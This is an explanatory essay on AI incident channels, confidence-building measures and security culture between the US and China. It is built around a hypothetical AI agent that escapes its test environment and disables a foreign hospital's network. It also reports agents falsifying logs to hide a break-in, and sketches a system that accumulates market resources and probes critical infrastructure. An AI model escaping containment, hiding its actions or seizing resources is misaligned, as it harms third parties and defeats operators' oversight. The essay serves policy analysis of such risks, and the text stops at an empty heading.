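# Security culture and situational awareness in managing AI risk between major powers

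## What security culture and situational awareness mean between rival powers

Security culture consists of the shared habits, duties and expectations that lead people and organisations to notice, report and correct dangers, even when doing so is difficult or against their own interests. Situational awareness, as governments use the phrase, is a state's working knowledge of what AI systems exist, what they can do and how people are using them, at home and in rival countries. Both ideas now figure in the debate over strategic risk, the chance that AI leads to war, escalation or large-scale harm between major powers, whether or not anyone intended it.

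A hypothetical case shows what the two ideas are for. A company in one country is testing an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long chains of actions with little supervision. The agent runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. During the test, it gets onto the open internet, breaks into a hospital network in a second country and disables it, so surgeons have to cancel operations. The second government can trace the traffic to the first country and see that the intrusion was skilful, and relations between the two countries happen to be bad at the time. It has to decide within hours whether the intrusion was a deliberate attack.

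To decide well, that government needs situational awareness, which here means knowing whether developers in the other country have agents that could do such a thing unprompted. It also depends on security culture in the country that caused the damage, where people have the most to lose by admitting fault. Someone at the company must have noticed the escape, told a superior instead of hiding it, and got word to an official who could contact the government deciding how to respond.

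### Where the idea of a security culture comes from

In 2002 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, replaced a 1992 text with its *Guidelines for the Security of Information Systems and Networks*, subtitled *Towards a Culture of Security*. The guidelines use the phrase to mean "a focus on security in the development of information systems and networks", along with new ways of thinking and behaving for the people who use them. *The Role of the 2002 Security Guidelines*, a later OECD history, calls the revision a paradigm shift and attributes it to the open internet, which connected participants' machines so widely that one participant's carelessness could harm others.

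Nine principles follow: awareness, responsibility, response, ethics, democracy, risk assessment, security design, security management and reassessment. Two apply directly to the hospital. The response principle is that participants should act quickly and co-operatively when an incident occurs and share what they know about threats, across borders where the rules permit. The ethics principle is that they should recognise that their action or inaction may harm others.

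Nuclear regulators developed the idea separately, for the people who guard dangerous material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out its version in *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008), a guide for governments and plant operators, and stressed that success ultimately depends on individuals. The IAEA's current definition, in *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017), describes nuclear security culture as the "assembly of characteristics, attitudes and behaviours of individuals, organizations and institutions" that serves to "support, enhance and sustain nuclear security". The 2008 wording lacked "and sustain", and adding it implies that culture can decay. In plainer language, the IAEA describes a workforce that stays vigilant, questions irregularities and takes the initiative when something unforeseen happens.

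The nuclear field also distinguishes security, which concerns deliberate acts such as theft and sabotage, from safety, which concerns accidents and has its own culture. AI debates tend to blur this distinction. HAEA's *Security culture*, a guideline from Hungary's nuclear regulator, defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. Safety and security are hard to separate between rival powers, because for the first few hours the victim cannot tell an accident from an attack. "Security culture" here therefore covers both.

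### What changes between two adversaries

Much of what sustains a security culture inside an organisation is missing between two hostile states. A power station has a director and a regulator who can order staff to report faults and punish those who conceal them. No one has that authority over Washington and Beijing. Even for nuclear material, the IAEA treats security as each state's own responsibility, and its guidance is not binding. The OECD guidelines are also voluntary.

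The OECD also assumed a common interest and a largely common outlook. Its "democracy" principle ties security to the values of a democratic society, including openness and the free flow of information. A one-party state has little reason to accept this principle, and two militaries with secrets to keep could hardly practise it under any form of government.

Candour is also riskier between rival powers than inside a nuclear plant. A technician who tells a colleague about a weak lock makes the plant safer, because everybody there wants to stop thieves and saboteurs. An official who tells a rival government about a weakness in a model may be showing a potential attacker how to exploit it. Sharing sound safety advice can be risky too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that collaboration between militaries on AI safety may make a competitor's systems more reliable,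 so that the competitor can field them sooner.

Security culture is also hard to see from outside. The IAEA assesses it with surveys, interviews, document reviews and observation, mostly carried out by the assessed organisation's own staff, and concedes that culture rests on intangibles such as beliefs and attitudes. No government will let a rival interview its engineers, so the rival has to infer the culture from whether warnings arrive, how quickly, and whether they turn out to be true.

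Between rival powers, security culture and situational awareness keep only part of their original meaning. Each government would hold its own developers and armed forces to strict habits of reporting, warn the other when a danger crosses the border, and treat the other's warnings as possibly honest. They could do this without trusting each other, as long as both expected to lose from the same accident. CSET argued on that basis for co-operation among the American, Chinese and Russian militaries, despite the strategic distrust among them.

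### Situational awareness as a state's knowledge

Situational awareness here means a government's knowledge of a rival's AI, which it can gain through information sharing or monitoring. Information sharing is routine exchange about risks, tests and safeguards, outside any emergency. Monitoring is the collection of evidence about a rival's AI from open sources, tests, satellites or intelligence, with or without the rival's consent. The phrase "situational awareness" can also refer to an AI model's knowledge of its own circumstances or to a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, but neither is meant here.

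Gaps in this knowledge often start within a country. CSET observed that no single office in the US government appeared to keep track of the country's official and unofficial AI safety dialogues with other powers, so officials might not know what their own side had already discussed. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), judged that domestic systems for reporting AI incidents were underdeveloped in both the United States and China, and warned that poor domestic visibility could cause confusion between the two countries. In the hospital case, the first government might honestly reply that it knows of no such agent even though one exists, and the victim would probably think it was lying.

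### Four routes to harm

AI can harm major powers through accidents, accidents mistaken for attacks, theft or misuse by third parties, and haste caused by rivalry. These risks overlap in practice, but they call for different remedies.

An AI accident can happen without ill will, and the most serious kind is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and its operators cannot promptly stop it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies normal accident theory, a body of work on failures in complex systems, and infers that severe incidents with general-purpose AI are inevitable over time. Audits before release will not catch everything, partly because some capabilities may appear only after deployment. The theory does not give a rate, however. There could be one disaster a year or one a century, and the difference matters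 to a government deciding how much to spend on precautions.

Not every AI mishap warrants contacting a foreign government. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes the slow deterioration of a model. It might also exclude an incident at a single hospital, depending on what "large-scale" means, even though the political danger of such an incident has little to do with its size.

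An accident can become a crisis if a rival power mistakes it for a deliberate act. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagined an American autonomous system that malfunctions, or loses contact with its swarm, in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell China's armed forces quickly that nobody had ordered the system's actions. The risk is older than AI. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an incoming American nuclear strike, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Michael Horowitz recounted the episode in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and noted that it involved no machine learning. He worries that a future officer, used to software that is nearly always correct, will not doubt it.

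AI can also cause the misreading. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to combine open sources with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the summary in the Chinese state-run Global Times, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Aircraft were already in the air and personnel were preparing to board when officials found the error, according to The New Republic's account of the CNN story, *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The story rests on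 unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the story is accurate, it is as much about domestic discipline as about diplomacy, because the US side made the mistake and caught it by checking again. A line to Beijing might have helped only if someone had thought to use it to ask about the cargo.

Third parties are another source of risk. Thieves might copy the weights of a frontier model, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Elmgren and Koh describe stolen weights spreading across global networks, and a compromised AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries at once. The interests of rival governments coincide most clearly in these cases because neither government is responsible. For the same reason, Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial acts by states from their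 proposed channel. This exclusion is sensible but hard to apply, because in the first hours after the hospital's systems fail, nobody knows whether a state attacked it.

Haste differs in that it harms nobody by itself but makes accidents, and probably thefts, more likely. Political scientists explain it through the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself leave others less secure, and they respond in kind. Applied to AI, this can produce a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because it expects the others to do so. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military AI did not meet the scholarly definition of an arms race. He cited an estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. But he worried that states that believed they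 were in a race would cut testing short.

His main example of the harm this can do is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The episode shows that haste can kill, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry causes haste, since the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and not a foreign competitor.

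Horowitz replied to such fears that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and that doubts about whether anyone can validate AI are a main obstacle to its adoption in the American forces. Scharre granted that military institutions have strong reasons to want robust equipment, but pointed out that they tolerate many accidents. Accidents accounted for nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020.

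### Confidence-building measures and arms control

A confidence-building measure, such as a notification or a hotline, makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without imposing a binding limit. Horowitz traces these measures to the Cold War, when they served partners and adversaries who shared an interest in avoiding accidental or inadvertent war. Ruhl offers two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as models for AI. The first, in 1963, set up a hotline, and the second, in 1971, covered communication about nuclear accidents and warnings of planned missile launches.

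Arms control, by contrast, limits what a state may build, test, own or deploy. Ruhl suggested that the United States and China notify each other of major AI training runs, the long computations that produce new models. That would be a confidence-building measure, because each side could still train whatever it liked. A limit on the size of those runs would be arms control. Each side would then give something up, want proof that the other had done the same, and be able to accuse the other of a breach.

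Confidence-building measures are therefore easier to agree on, and they don't require the two sides to be equal in strength or to settle who is ahead. But they also do less. A hotline leaves every dangerous system in place, and either side can decline to answer it. A notification can be false. These measures guard only against a war that neither side wants, so they do little to stop a government that wants one. That aim matches what Horowitz means by strategic stability, a condition in which neither side feels pressed to strike first, so that any war would have to be deliberate.

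An incident channel is a standing line, with named staff and procedures, through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. An incident notification is a voluntary, factual message sent through that channel about a particular malfunction, theft, misuse or loss of control. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because they think "reporting" suggests a duty owed to a regulator. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two governments also develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents.

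Deterrence by sabotage is a third approach, in which rivals hold each other back by threatening to disable any AI project that nears dominance. It is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). MAIM and confidence-building, which relies on explanation, could interfere with each other. For example, a government that expects sabotage could mistake an ordinary data-centre breakdown for the start of it.

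### The question between competitors

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to set up a direct line for serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue around it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech, he said the two countries would keep competing. The central question is whether such measures work between governments that are trying to beat each other.

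Security culture and situational awareness may be unnecessary if customers and generals reject unreliable AI, because competition then already rewards safety and a separate system of warnings and exchanges adds work for little gain. This argument is strongest for accidents and haste, where the developer of a bad system may suffer for its failures. It is weaker for a hospital that bought nothing from the developer and had no chance to choose a safer supplier. It barely applies to misreading, because a rival can mistake the purpose of a system that works exactly as its makers intended.

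Direct evidence on either point is scarce. Governments classify most of their crisis communications, as Ruhl noted of hotlines, and nobody can test whether a crisis would have ended differently without a hotline.

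## What the proposed measures contain

Designs for a channel between Washington and Beijing start with domestic rules, because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have not reported to it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, described a sequence in which each government first requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

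### Reporting duties for developers

Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, found no US federal law that specifically obliges AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, promised to find and fix safety problems. They did not promise to notify a regulator, and the accord sets no deadlines for doing so.

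The government also has little money to check what companies tell it. Its main testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers.

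China's government has far more power over its companies, but different institutions hold its expertise and its authority. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight divided among the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead AI regulator, and several ministries and commissions. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's models or logs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a similar problem in both capitals, arguing that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action, a leaders' agreement yields "a channel rather than a process".

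China requires providers of generative AI to stop illegal content or misuse "promptly", correct the fault and inform the authorities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The 2025 cybersecurity incident rules from the CAC, the national regulator, set specific deadlines, which the law firm Hunton describes in *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell its supervising authority and the police, and for a major incident the authority then has 30 minutes to tell the CAC. Most other operators have four hours to tell the provincial office, which then has one hour to tell the CAC. On paper, news of a major incident therefore reaches the CAC within 90 minutes in the first case and five hours in the second.

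However, those rules define an incident by its harm to the Chinese state, society or economy. They might not cover a Chinese AI agent that escaped and disabled only a foreign hospital, even though a foreign government would want to hear about such an event.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a fuller list of what a report must contain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must describe the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. These deadlines suit a regulator who wants to learn from a failure, but they are too slow for a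 foreign ministry trying to head off a crisis the same night.

Very short deadlines can also prevent thorough analysis. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cautioned against such timelines in slides that appear as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency. An early notice that states what is missing, followed by corrections, would avoid most of this problem.

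### Staff who raise concerns

In 2024 the US Commerce Department was considering whether to require quarterly reports from developers of powerful models. That duty would fall on the company, whose managers may have reasons to delay. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that individual employees and outside parties have their own voluntary way to report to the government. IAPS also wanted officials to be able to ask for reports between quarters, since a sudden breakthrough might otherwise go unreported for weeks, and to pass safety-critical information to other agencies.

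Employees are unlikely to report a risk if they expect to lose their jobs for it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. A related IAPS proposal by Joe O'Brien, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, concerns dangers that nobody has yet acted on. IAPS asks who should be told first, and how, if a tester discovers that a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This matters for a bilateral channel because the first official to hear may not know that the channel exists.

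### Protecting model weights

For theft, the main domestic measure is protection of the weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, catalogued 38 ways to steal them and defined five security levels. Each level is named for the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
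- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops the standard operations of the most capable state services.
- SL5 stops those services' top-priority operations.

A developer reaches higher security levels by keeping fewer copies of the weights, storing them on closely monitored machines, and letting fewer people access them. It also restricts the interfaces through which data can leave, encrypts the weights even while the model is running, and hires outsiders to try to steal them. Nevo and colleagues expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach the top level.

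Washington and Beijing each benefit if the other's developers reach SL3, because neither wants a criminal gang running a frontier model. But SL4 and SL5 are defences against each other's spies. A government might therefore share advice on stopping criminals and insiders, but it would have strong reason to keep the rest of its methods secret.

None of this protects a model whose developer publishes the weights, as several leading Chinese companies do. Lee and Hedlin point to a framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia as a possible template. It sorts models into three zones. Green models are safe to release in full, yellow models call for staged release or access through a hosted service while testing continues, and red models must be reviewed before release.

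### Rehearsed response

The Frontier Model Forum warned against assuming that a duty to report incidents brings the ability to respond to them. NIST is working on response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the agency's plans to revise its main guide to handling cyber incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and another might cover misuse and malfunction. A separate document would offer voluntary principles for capable agents that act outside their intended task during training and evaluation, which closely matches the hospital case.

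NIST also plans work on logging, so that investigators have a trustworthy record of what a system did. It may run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. Attendees at the workshop behind the plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If so, participants in the exercises have to decide, before a real emergency, who may switch a system off without asking permission.

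China has also begun to prepare for AI emergencies. Elmgren and Koh note that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

### The two IAPS designs

IAPS published two connected designs for the link between the governments. The broader one is Godek and Elmgren's AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID), through which the governments would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information on risks, incidents and domestic governance, set up notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident. A telephone line alone does not provide for such consultations and reviews. In them, weeks after the hospital's systems came back, its government could ask what had gone wrong in the test and what the developer had changed.

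The two sides would phase in the dialogue. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would run it, with subgroups for particular subjects. Godek and Elmgren want the subgroups to include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, on both the military and the civilian side. They borrowed the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. The two sides would leave military AI in the physical world, such as autonomous ships, to that forum and other existing defence channels, which they would first adapt.

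The second design, by Elmgren and Koh, concentrates on notification. They argue that existing lines fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A call on the defence telephone link between the two militaries, for example, requires 48 hours' notice. Whoever answers may not know enough about AI to judge what the caller is describing, and the two governments have no agreed definitions. Political quarrels have also interrupted the older lines.

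The channel Elmgren and Koh propose would link only the United States and China, the two leaders in frontier AI, to keep other countries' agendas out of it. It would be voluntary and carry no enforceable commitments. Elmgren and Koh expect American officials to worry that Beijing will ask for concessions in return for taking part. They respond that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both feel they need it about equally. That depends on the two governments' perceptions of the risk staying aligned, and Elmgren and Koh claim only "some signs" of alignment so far.

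Civilian agencies would host the line, because military contacts tend to be disrupted first when relations worsen. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with CAISI supplying technical knowledge. State already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms-control messages with Moscow, and CAISI has agreements to test models from major developers before release. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the CAC, or the CAC could lead, which would give quicker access to technical staff. The CAC has both a Party identity and a state identity, and Elmgren and Koh would have it take part under its state identity.

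The messages would carry factual, technical information about incidents. Attribution, intelligence exchange and wider disputes over AI governance would be left to other channels. An incident would qualify only if it met Elmgren and Koh's definition, which includes the need for an urgent, large-scale response.

Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers to govern when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case. Their post, a preview of a longer report, does not spell the tiers out, but it draws on three categories from the Frontier Model Forum:

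| Activity | When it happens | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously | Both ways | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set time | One way, usually company to authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Both ways | Containment and repair |

If the tiers follow these categories, most traffic would be in the first tier. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges in any case, to keep the line "operationally warm". Staff who trade routine messages every month learn each other's vocabulary and find out when a phone number has changed. Routine use also makes an urgent call less alarming than it would be on a line used only in emergencies.

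### Ruhl's advance notices

Ruhl proposes a broader measure, an AI hotline that would cover military as well as civilian systems. It could be a new line or an agreement to use the existing ones for AI incidents. Under a companion agreement, each side could also notify the other of major training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems as it deploys them. Unlike the IAPS notices, which report something that has already gone wrong, these would be sent while systems were working as planned, so that a rival could interpret a new deployment correctly before it caused alarm.

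Giving advance notice, however, requires a government to know more about training runs in its own country. In June 2024, Ruhl cited as a parallel President Biden's executive order, which required companies to tell the US government about their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so an American official who wanted to notify Beijing now would first have to learn of the run from a company with no federal duty to report it. The two governments would also have to decide what "major" means, which Ruhl left open.

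In one of his scenarios, China learns that a leading civilian developer in a third country has trained an advanced system that is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing calls Washington, and the two may have minutes to act. Neither government is at fault, so Beijing has nothing to admit. But neither controls the developer, and the conversation would quickly move well beyond technical facts to what each was prepared to do.

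### The 2023 workshop's list

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports a wider set of seven measures from a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held in 2023. They apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Companies could carry out several of the measures without waiting for a government.

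| Measure | What it would involve | A difficulty that the workshop's report raised |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | A direct line to clarify who or what caused an escalation | A third power might exploit crisis talks between the other two |
| Incident sharing | A database of security incidents, perhaps with a focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour | Nobody had settled what counts as an incident |
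| System cards | Documents on a model's uses, limits and test results | Rivals may exaggerate or understate what a model can do |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Marks that trace content to the system that made it | People can remove or forge the marks |
| Joint red teaming | Experts from several parties probing a model for dangerous abilities | Export rules restrict some weapons-related information |
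| Tabletop exercises | Officials talking through an imagined crisis together | Even simulations are hard to organise where trust is low |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Common tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests | Refusals cover only dangers that people already know about |

Workshop participants also considered lighter steps, such as a government publishing its procedure for approving AI systems or naming the officials who must approve the most worrying ones. Naming them would reveal almost nothing about the technology, and a rival would know who was responsible for the decision to deploy a system.

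### Routine exchange

Most of these plans start with common definitions because the other measures depend on them. The OECD separates an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to one. The hazard category is very wide. OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the organisation's monitor classified a news report about possible US-China talks as a hazard because the report mentioned the potential for AI-driven crises. A channel that carried every hazard in that sense would give its staff more reports than they could handle.

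Experts who spoke to VOA differed on which AI incidents would prompt a notice. Triolo expected one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more notices, including some about break-ins that hurt nobody. That might be an advantage, since minor cases give both sides practice.

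Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that even a well-defined trigger works only if somebody holds the data that would show it has been met. If the trigger is "more than ten hospitals affected", the developer cannot apply it, because only the victims' government can count the hospitals.

A shared template would save time in an emergency. Elmgren and Koh suggest building one from the OECD's common reporting framework, the public AI Incident Database and CSET's framework for classifying AI harms. A draft US-China scheme, *Incident reporting*, proposes a short summary with a model card, the nature of the failure, whether the operators have contained it, its impact and the next steps. The scheme would allow 48 hours for reporting, and reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

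Templates can also mislead. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the EU's draft reporting guidance assumes a single system is at fault. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and almost a trillion dollars of market value vanished within minutes. Nobody could have accurately described that event on a form with one box for the responsible system. The same problem could arise with two AI agents from different countries, and each government would be tempted to name the other's agent as the one responsible.

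Testing methods are probably the easiest thing to exchange, at least in general form. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical best practice that excludes export controls and includes experts alongside senior officials. A proposal in The Diplomat (2024) would focus on agreeing to existing standards and finding ways to share safety information that the other side will believe and act on. The official talks may partly meet these aims, since US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

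Shoker and colleagues argue that research on performance is separate from research on safety, so rivals can co-operate on safety while withholding their performance work. The separation is not complete, because safer systems are easier to field, as CSET points out. It also fails for some test material. A description of how to check whether a model helps with hacking is fairly harmless to share, but attackers could use the list of prompts that succeeded as instructions.

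### The hospital case, step by step

Suppose that the developer in the hospital case is American and the hospital is Chinese. The times below are invented, and they are optimistic.

At 09:40 the agent leaves its test environment and enters the hospital's network. By 10:00 the hospital's screens are dark and its technicians know that something is wrong. If the authorities class the hospital as critical infrastructure and the incident as major, the CAC should hear of it by 11:30 under China's reporting rules. The technicians can tell that the traffic came from the United States, but not that it came from a test.

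The developer finds out at noon, when an engineer notices connections that the test should not have made. She tells her manager, and the company cuts off the agent at 12:15. No federal law requires the company to notify anyone. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The 15-day report goes to the state's emergency office, which has no channel to Beijing. Suppose the company calls CAISI anyway at 14:00. CAISI's staff question the engineers and brief the State Department, which sends a message at 15:00. It might read as follows.

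> At about 09:40 today an AI agent under test at an American company left its test environment and entered the network of at least one hospital in your country. Nobody ordered this. The company cut off the agent at 12:15 and has seen no activity since, but it cannot yet rule out copies on other machines. We attach the network addresses that the agent used and the time of each connection. Please check other hospitals for the same traces. We will write again within four hours.

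The message leaves out the model's design, the flaw in the test environment and probably the company's name. It is harder to decide whether to describe the weakness in the hospital's software. The hospital needs to know about it to fix it, and other hospitals may have the same weakness. But Beijing would also learn from the description that an American model can find and exploit such a weakness unaided. A reasonable compromise would be to name the software that needs repair without saying how the agent got in.

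Chinese officials can verify much of this. They can match the addresses and times against the hospital's logs and see whether the traffic stopped at 12:15. If they check other hospitals and find an unnoticed intrusion, the message becomes more credible, because an attacker would normally keep quiet about a foothold the victim had missed. This still isn't proof, since an attacker might reveal one foothold to protect another.

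The other state's officials care most about the statement "Nobody ordered this", but it is the one they are least able to check, so they could mistake an AI agent's accidental escape for a deliberate act. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned of this kind of misreading. Routinely exchanging test results before any incident would help a little, because officials who had seen results for such agents would at least know that an escape was possible.

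This process can fail well before anyone drafts a message. The engineer might never see the connections, since AI agents may try to hide their activity. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models did so by falsifying logs when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Reuters reporting that VOA cites. If the engineer does see the connections, a manager may investigate for a week before telling anyone outside the company. The company's lawyers may also advise silence, since an admission could lead the hospital to sue.

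Inside the US government, an official could decide that an intrusion at one hospital does not call for a "large-scale" response and so falls below the threshold. Another might suspect that an American intelligence agency was behind the intrusion after all, and hold the message until someone has asked the agencies. These checks are sensible, but each takes time.

Even in the optimistic version, Beijing knows about an intrusion from the United States for three and a half hours, from 11:30 to 15:00, without hearing from Washington. Chinese officials can use the channel to ask first, but someone in Beijing has to think an accident is likely enough to be worth asking about, and has to accept that asking will reveal to Washington how badly the hospital has suffered.

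The message could also reach the wrong people. If the CAC hosts the channel, the American notice and the hospital's report arrive at the same agency, and an alert official can connect them within minutes. If the notice goes to the Foreign Ministry instead, a duty officer without technical training has to work out which office needs it. The police have had the hospital's report since 11:00 and may be treating the incident as a foreign attack.

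## The argument that competition is enough, and its critics

Few people claim outright that competition alone would make AI safe, but many hold one of three narrower views. Some expect customers and armed forces to refuse unreliable systems, some think the more careful country can protect everyone by staying well ahead, and others expect rivals to hold each other back. The last two views conflict, because a country would want to prevent its rival from keeping a long lead.

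### Customers, courts and generals

A developer whose product fails can expect to lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has selfish reasons to be careful. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made the legal part of this argument in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for or endorsed a slower pace. KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) reports that he told them they needed nobody's permission to slow down and faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Trump gives criminal law a similar role. Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reports that he told Time magazine that companies should police themselves and that his guardrail was the Justice Department and the FBI.

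This approach needs no agreement with Beijing, and it leaves decisions to the people who know each system best. But it assumes that whoever skimps on precautions pays for the resulting damage, which is often roughly true within one country but much less so across a border. The Chinese hospital would have to establish which agent broke in and then win a case against an American company. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, and the damage from a war set off by its mistake would far exceed that.

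Liability depends on the law behind it, and the Trump administration has tried to remove some of that law. In December 2025 Trump confirmed that he would sign an order overriding state AI rules. Under a draft of the order, the attorney general would set up a task force to challenge those rules in court, according to *Trump says he'll sign executive order blocking state AI regulations* (Duffy, 2025). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, complained that some states wanted to "fine the heck out of" companies that made a misstep. But such fines are one way to make careless developers bear the cost of their mistakes. A single federal rulebook could impose the same costs, but only if it included similar penalties.

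States weigh what they could gain from AI as well as what could go wrong. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. A state may be more willing to take such a risk with AI if it expects the winner of the race to gain supremacy, because only the winner would benefit while everyone would share the danger.

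Michael Horowitz has argued that generals, too, have reason to insist on equipment that works, but he adds a qualification in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Early in a technology's life, users often think it works better than it does, and overconfident users stop looking for errors. Later they may distrust a system that has become better than its reputation. An army will therefore reject an unreliable system only once it knows the system is unreliable. That is very hard to find out in nuclear early warning, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks and developers would have to train the software on simulated ones.

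A government that values reliability may still prefer a risky system to none if it fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. Horowitz expects states that are sure they could retaliate to avoid dangerous uses of AI, and less confident states to take more risks. The Soviet Perimeter system is an example of this temptation, although it used no machine learning. By most accounts, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

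### Staying well ahead

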